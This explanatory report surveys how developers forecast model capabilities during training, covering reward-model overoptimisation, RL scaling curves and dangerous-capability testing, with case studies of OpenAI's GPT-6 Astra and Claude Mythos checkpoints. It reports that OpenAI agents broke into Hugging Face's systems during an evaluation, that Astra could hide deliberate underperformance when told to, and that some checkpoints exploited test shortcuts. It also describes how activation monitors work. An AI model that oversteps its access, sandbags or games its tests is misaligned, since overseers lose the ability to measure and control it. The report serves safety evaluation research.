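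Tasks kept out of training provided a more stable comparison. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of them, and people couldn't do those either. On probe tasks unlike those in training, the agents still experimented, recognised when they had succeeded and tended to cooperate. Like Baker's group, the researchers also fine-tuned agents on new tasks, and report that they adapted quickly. These results are good evidence that the finished agents had broad ability, but they don't show how early the probe tasks could have predicted it.

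### Rewards from a learned model

For tasks such as giving advice, no simple rule can score an answer. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answers they prefer, and use its score as the reward. Training a model to raise this score also encourages answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for large numbers of human judgements. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to score well on a proxy, and checked its answers with the gold model.

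The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.4, and a proxy score that simply equals $d$, training would go like this:

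| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the model was improving throughout, but by the last row it is no better than when it started. Under the formula, the model returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants are.

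Training must be finding answers that the reward model systematically overrates, because random errors alone can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, true quality would rise about half as much as the proxy score and, under the usual assumptions about noise, would never fall.

The gold score was easier to forecast than the reward itself. The group also studied best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Here the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Developers who can get some trustworthy scores early on may therefore be able to predict when further optimisation will start to do harm.

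Larger proxy models delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss resist over-optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that holds, a proxy's validation loss would help predict how far developers can trust its scores. But real preferences are less consistent than those of the gold model, which always preferred the answer it scored higher.

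*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's group varied the number of comparisons but didn't find an explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore still lack a reliable way to calculate how far they can optimise against a given set of preferences before performance declines.

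### Rewards that a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the reward can depend only on whether the model got it right. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A model that gets a share $p$ of its attempts right has an average reward of $2p-1$, so its pass rate is its average reward on another scale.

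They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, every 100 steps. Rewards on the training problems would have been harder to interpret. Their recipe, ScaleRL, permanently drops a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts, so the remaining problems get harder. To the held-out pass rates they fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

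where $C$ is the compute in GPU-hours, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. The model makes half of its total gain by $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to GPU-hours 1,500 to 50,000 of their largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, and extended it to 100,000. The forecast ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points, so the researchers allow a margin of 2 points when comparing ceilings.

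The table shows pass rates for two batch sizes, calculated from the published constants and an invented starting pass rate of 30%. The 100,000-hour run used the larger batch.

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

At 50,000 hours the large-batch run had made 93% of its total gain. The second half of the run added 1.6 points in this example, and would have added at most about 3 whatever the starting rate. A forecast of no further progress would therefore have been nearly as accurate as the fitted curve's. The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of curve, since a power law fitted to the same measurements gave a ceiling of 100%.

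Choosing between the two batch sizes is a harder test. The smaller batch is far ahead at 5,000 hours and still leads at 20,000, but it ends up worse. Fitting a curve to each run could predict this before the lines cross, unlike comparing the latest pass rates. But by 5,000 hours the large-batch run had made only a fifth of its gain, so its ceiling would be hard to estimate that early. The group's extrapolations to larger budgets mostly start halfway through the run.

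The share of answers that hit the length limit was also a warning sign in their runs, separate from reward and test scores. When it reached 10% to 15%, training usually became unstable and performance didn't recover. The entropy of the model's answers (how much they vary) was less helpful. It was nearly identical at each step for the two batch sizes, although the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks.

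### Beyond the training problems

Held-out problems from the training collection test the same kind of ability that the model is practising. Khatri's group forecast the pass rate on these problems, rather than performance on other benchmarks. They report that the two usually improve together, but some runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while the held-out pass rate was still rising.

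In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same type of forecast on other benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and extended them to step 350, at nearly double the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for programming and planning.

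They fitted both Khatri's curve and a simpler one that adds the same number of points each time compute doubles. Both curves fitted the results up to step 200 very well and were almost indistinguishable over that range. Afterwards, the first model kept improving roughly as the simpler curve predicted, while the second model levelled off as Khatri's curve predicted. So a close fit to the early results didn't show which curve would forecast the later results better.

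Training on the same mathematics problems also changed the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks. The mathematics reward doesn't measure these changes, so a developer who cares about those tasks has to test them directly.

Even within one subject, the average pass rate can rise while the model stops solving some problems. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time before training, and 90% and 0% of the time after. The average pass rate (Pass@1) rises from 15.5% to 45%, but Pass@1024 drops from almost 100% to 50%.

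Cheng and colleagues often saw this combination, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The combination may arise partly because training narrows the choice of methods. Over 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

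These results matter for final capability because a serious attempt to elicit it can give the model many tries and use a program to pick out the right answer. A model with a higher reward may then be less capable than one with a lower reward.

### Predicting the outcome before reinforcement learning starts

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and they tend to continue with the version that has the best test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is a good choice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, using over a million GPU-hours. In one set of Llama3-8B models, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score afterwards.

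Some ways of raising the early score limited later progress. Fine-tuning with eight passes over the same solutions gave a higher score than two passes did, but a lower score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also brought quick gains that didn't last. Kang and colleagues found that Pass@64 and the loss on worked solutions kept out of fine-tuning predicted the final score better than the early score did. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final score.

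| Model | What varied in fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 probably predicts final capability well because this kind of training learns nothing from a problem on which every sampled answer fails. It samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem a fifth of the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 20%, but Pass@64 is 20% for the first and nearly 100% for the second. Only the second gives training correct answers to reinforce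 on every problem.

The held-out loss in this experiment is a task loss, and it beat the usual test. But, like loss on general text, it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, though it takes at least 64 attempts per question. The group left Qwen3 models out of the table's comparison because their final scores were all about the same, so even these predictors may be of little use where fine-tuning makes no difference.

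For open-ended tasks, the choice of test matters even more. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a weak correlation between base models' scores on knowledge exams such as MMLU and their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades medical advice against detailed criteria. Giving good advice requires more than recalling facts, and the instruction-tuned versions also differ in how their developers trained them.

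The group's alternative is to give a base model a good answer and a flawed one of similar length, and check whether it assigns the good one a higher probability. Scores on this test correlated above 0.90 with results after instruction tuning. The group then trained three models on HealthBench with reinforcement learning, and they ranked in the predicted order, with a 4-billion-parameter model ahead of a 7-billion one. A random guess at the order of three models would be right one time in six. The 7-billion model had assigned the good answer a higher probability in only 40.7% of the HealthBench pairs, where guessing should give 50%, so trouble with the test format may have affected its score. The evidence is promising, but most of it comes from finished models of different families rather than candidates that a single developer might choose between.

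### Predicting which problems will improve

Two models with the same final score may have learned to solve different problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examines 18 models that various groups post-trained from two 1.5-billion-parameter base models. It focuses on competition mathematics problems that the base model solved at least once, but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. The gain on a problem is the pass rate after post-training minus the pass rate before.

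Duan predicted a new run's gains from those of one existing model post-trained from the same base. The rank correlation across problems was 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second. Signals from the base model itself, such as its pass rate or the probability it gave to a correct solution, reached at most 0.36 and 0.17.

Part of this advantage comes from how the gains are calculated. Both gains are measured from the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, so if that estimate is too low by chance, both gains look too large. With separate estimates, the existing model's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best base-model signal. The existing model still predicts better, but by less than the first figures suggest.

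Duan also estimated how predictable the gains were. If the average gains of two halves of the runs have a correlation $r$, the average over all of the runs has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and no signal available beforehand can be expected to correlate with that average above $\sqrt{R}$. A value of 0.67 for $r$, for example, gives a limit of 0.90. The actual limits were 0.89 and 0.90 for independent runs. So the average gains were highly predictable in principle, but signals available before training captured only 30% and 24% of the variation that could be explained. For pass rates after training, the shares were 54% and 58%, because a model that was already better at a problem usually stays better at it. A study that predicts only final scores can therefore make a signal look more informative about the effect of training than it is.

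The method requires an earlier post-trained version of the same base model. Results from a different model are a poor substitute, because the gains from the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25. A developer training a new base model would have to post-train it once first, much as 801-30B's developers briefly fine-tuned its checkpoints.

### When a separate test adds information

In self-play, the reward has no fixed scale, so testing against almost any fixed opponent or set of tasks adds information. With a learned reward model, separate tests become more valuable as training goes on. At first the reward and the quality of the answers rise together, so a few tests are enough. Tracking the KL divergence takes little compute, and developers can test more often as the model moves away from its starting point. They can't apply one method's safe KL limit to another, because Gao's group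 found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement.

When a program checks the answers, testing on more problems of the same kind mainly makes the estimate more precise. Testing on different subjects or allowing more attempts reveals more. A test in another format can also show whether a rise in reward reflects a new ability. One of Duan's base models often failed to end with an answer in the required form. Training corrected this, and gains tended to be larger on problems where it had happened more often. Duan also cites research in which even spurious rewards improved that model's mathematics scores. A developer could check whether format matters by giving the starting model a few-shot test. If the model does much better than with a bare prompt, part of the later rise in reward probably comes from learning the format.

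## Tests during training at frontier developers

Developers of the largest models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems. Most studies so far test whether a signal can identify the better of two models or predict a benchmark score. For a dangerous ability, it also matters how early the warning comes, because the developer needs time to act on it.

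### Why the warning has to come early

Safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the framework, the company starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a danger threshold, before formally deciding that it has. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an elaborate monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

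Developers also use their models before releasing them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company put into limited internal use after the usual tests. Employees saw failures that those tests had missed, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring.

Harm can occur even earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already noted that new capabilities and risks can appear during a model's development. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, now reports in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier, during development.

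### When the rules require tests

The research organisation METR compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a timetable for tests, which can take place during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies differ in what triggers a test.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Reaching High can therefore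 serve as a warning for Critical. For self-improvement, OpenAI explicitly says that by the time a model reaches High, the company should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, it decides in advance which score would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. During development, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess if its forecasts and threat models suggest that an unreleased model could cause severe harm. The framework's rules on testing don't specify how to make the forecast or how often to test, and they don't set a level of loss or compute that triggers a test. OpenAI could base a forecast on loss, the scores of earlier models or its experts'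 judgement.

OpenAI's framework has no numerical safety margin. The company treats each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and tries to raise that bound by testing with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

OpenAI has since proposed more checks during development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. A review between stages would not catch an ability that appears in the middle of a run.

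Compute has a clearer role in legislation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in this category and those that fall under California's law on frontier AI. The EU's code of practice for such models (2025) asks developers to run quick tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by compute or training stage. It also asks for a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests may have missed. Developers can easily apply a compute threshold before training starts, because they know roughly how much compute a run will use. But the threshold only determines which models need scrutiny and doesn't establish whether they are dangerous.

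Early versions of two company policies used compute to schedule tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for a test after every sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these intervals mainly illustrate how such a rule works.

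Effective compute treats better training methods as if they were extra compute, and loss is one way to estimate it. In the fit by Kaplan's group, four times as much compute multiplies the loss by $4^{-0.05}$, or 0.93. A new method that lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.87 with the same amount of compute is thus equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. Developers can then use loss to decide when to run the next test, and use the test to measure what the model can do. A model that has just passed could still gain almost another factor of four in effective compute before its next test, so the warning threshold has to be well below the dangerous level.

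### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules to Astra, an unreleased model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and tests from the preceding few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
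| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on its advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, rather than to the Astra tests. The tests did lead to stricter rules for work with Astra, including encrypting its checkpoints and monitoring all its tool use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra models also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before employees could use them.

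OpenAI acted before it was sure, which makes sense when a missed danger costs much more than a false alarm. Suppose that a pause costs $C$, that continuing without safeguards would cost $H$ if the model had the dangerous ability, and that the probability of this is $p$. If the pause would prevent the harm, it is worth its cost when

$$pH > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as the pause, the developer should pause once the probability of harm exceeds 2%. Under this rule, a test could justify a pause even if it is too imprecise to forecast a score.

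The confirmation came 25 days after the first announcement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI bases it on automated tests and on trials that its experts supervised without giving the model ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the trials in more detail. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In another trial, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

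An outside assessment by Irregular, a security company, was less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical level is therefore a judgement about mixed evidence, and a forecaster would have to predict that judgement as well as the test scores.

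It is unclear how early the August tests came. OpenAI's announcement calls Astra an "upcoming" model but does not say which checkpoint was tested or at what stage of training. The system card mentions tests of interim checkpoints but does not connect them to the August finding. Since OpenAI released the model 27 days later, the tests probably came late in its development.

OpenAI also doesn't report whether Astra improved between the two announcements. It attributes the confirmation to further evidence and tests, so both assessments may have been of much the same model. In that case, the August tests detected an ability Astra already had, rather than predicting one it would gain later. They still gave OpenAI several weeks to strengthen its safeguards before release. But OpenAI published no loss-based forecast, so this case can't show whether one would have given an earlier warning, a later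 one or none.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Tests of two versions of one model come closer to the comparison a developer needs. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack on a computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, but ten attempts are too few to measure either success rate well.

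| Checkpoint | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The intervals, calculated here from the published counts, overlap considerably. A matching interval for the difference between the two rates runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 60. Fisher's exact test asks how often nine successes, divided at random between two sets of ten attempts, would end up at least this unevenly split:

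$$P = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}} \approx 0.37$$

Two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, but this result alone is weak evidence for that. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result would cover only one simulated network.

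The earlier result is much stronger evidence that the model could already carry out the attack. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At 60% per attempt, that chance is above 99.9%. For an attacker who can keep trying, most of the increase in the chance of success had therefore happened by the earlier checkpoint.

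Failures are less informative than successes. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. The time allowed also matters. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser, so a 24-hour test would have recorded a failure. An early result therefore shows that the checkpoint can do at least this much under the test conditions, but not how much more it could do with other tools or what further training will add.

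The test result sets a floor only for the capability of the checkpoint tested. The finished model could be less capable, as when the smallest Pythia model lost much of its copying mechanism later in training. A dangerous checkpoint still needs protection however the run ends, because someone could steal it.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

Developers can easily underestimate an unfinished model that has not yet learned a test's format, although brief fine-tuning helps. They can also underestimate late checkpoints on tests of dangerous abilities, because those checkpoints may have learned to refuse the requests in the tests.

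Astra's score on one biology test depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. If these are simple shares of the 60 questions, the model answered 38 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused 16.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Score | Above the 80% threshold? |
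|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% | No |
| Leave them out | 86% | Yes |
| Count them as right | 90% | Yes |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions. This assumes the model would do as well on them as on the others, which may not be true if it tends to refuse the harder or more dangerous ones. OpenAI's method gives an upper limit for these questions and is the more cautious choice for an alarm.

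OpenAI also tests versions of its models that it has trained not to refuse. These versions do not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. OpenAI reports the higher score, which is sensible when the aim is to measure the most a model can do.

### Tests that become too easy

Developers also can't use a test to detect further gains in capability once models solve nearly all of it, because later checkpoints have little room to score higher. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to detect the High cyber level because recent models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. ExploitBench requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks.

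Some of the score may also have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. New problems make the test useful again, at least for a while, but scores on the new version can't be added directly to a trend from the old one. Developers would need to run both versions on several earlier models to connect the two series.

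All-or-nothing scoring can hide early progress here too. ExploitGym, a set of 869 similar challenges, counts only complete attacks, while ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 steps towards a full attack. That makes ExploitBench more suitable for early warning. But nobody has shown how to use its partial scores to predict when models will begin to complete attacks, and the last few steps may be much harder than the others.

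### Models that recognise a test

A more worrying objection is that a model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly. In OpenAI's experiments, Astra could sometimes do this without being caught when researchers told it to underperform and hide it. This shows that Astra can hide an ability under those conditions, not that it did so in its ordinary tests. Under OpenAI's framework, the response is either to find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress.

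Even if a model deliberately underperforms, its test result still shows the minimum it can do. It can't fake breaking into a system if the test checks that it really did. But a failure is less reassuring, because the model may have failed on purpose. Tests are therefore better at revealing dangerous capabilities than at showing that a model is safe.

A test can overstate an ability as well as understate it, because a model may succeed without solving the intended problem. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim checkpoints learned from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would. To guard against such shortcuts, ExploitGym uses a second model to check that each attack used the intended flaw.

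Testing can also be dangerous itself, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A realistic hacking test gives the model tools and a target, whereas a developer can calculate the loss on a fixed text without letting the model take any action. In August 2026, OpenAI paused many evaluations and training runs until it could run them in better-isolated environments. Loss therefore has an advantage over frequent tests of dangerous abilities, which are harder to run safely than the ordinary benchmarks that developers run on every checkpoint.

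### What loss cannot supply

To estimate a dangerous ability from loss alone, a developer would need a curve that links the two, and nobody has published one. The developer would have to derive it from earlier models that already had some of the ability, as with the forecasts for GPT-4 and the loss thresholds that Du's group found.

Hardly any models have reached the Critical cyber level, and Astra was the first that OpenAI placed there. If a developer had the losses of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the same text, and loss alone determined the ability, the developer could conclude only that the threshold lay somewhere between the two losses. The models may also differ in their training data, tools and reinforcement learning, any of which could have produced the ability without a matching change in loss. Loss on general text would be an especially poor guide to an ability acquired through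 reinforcement learning, because that stage rewards successful actions rather than accurate prediction of text.
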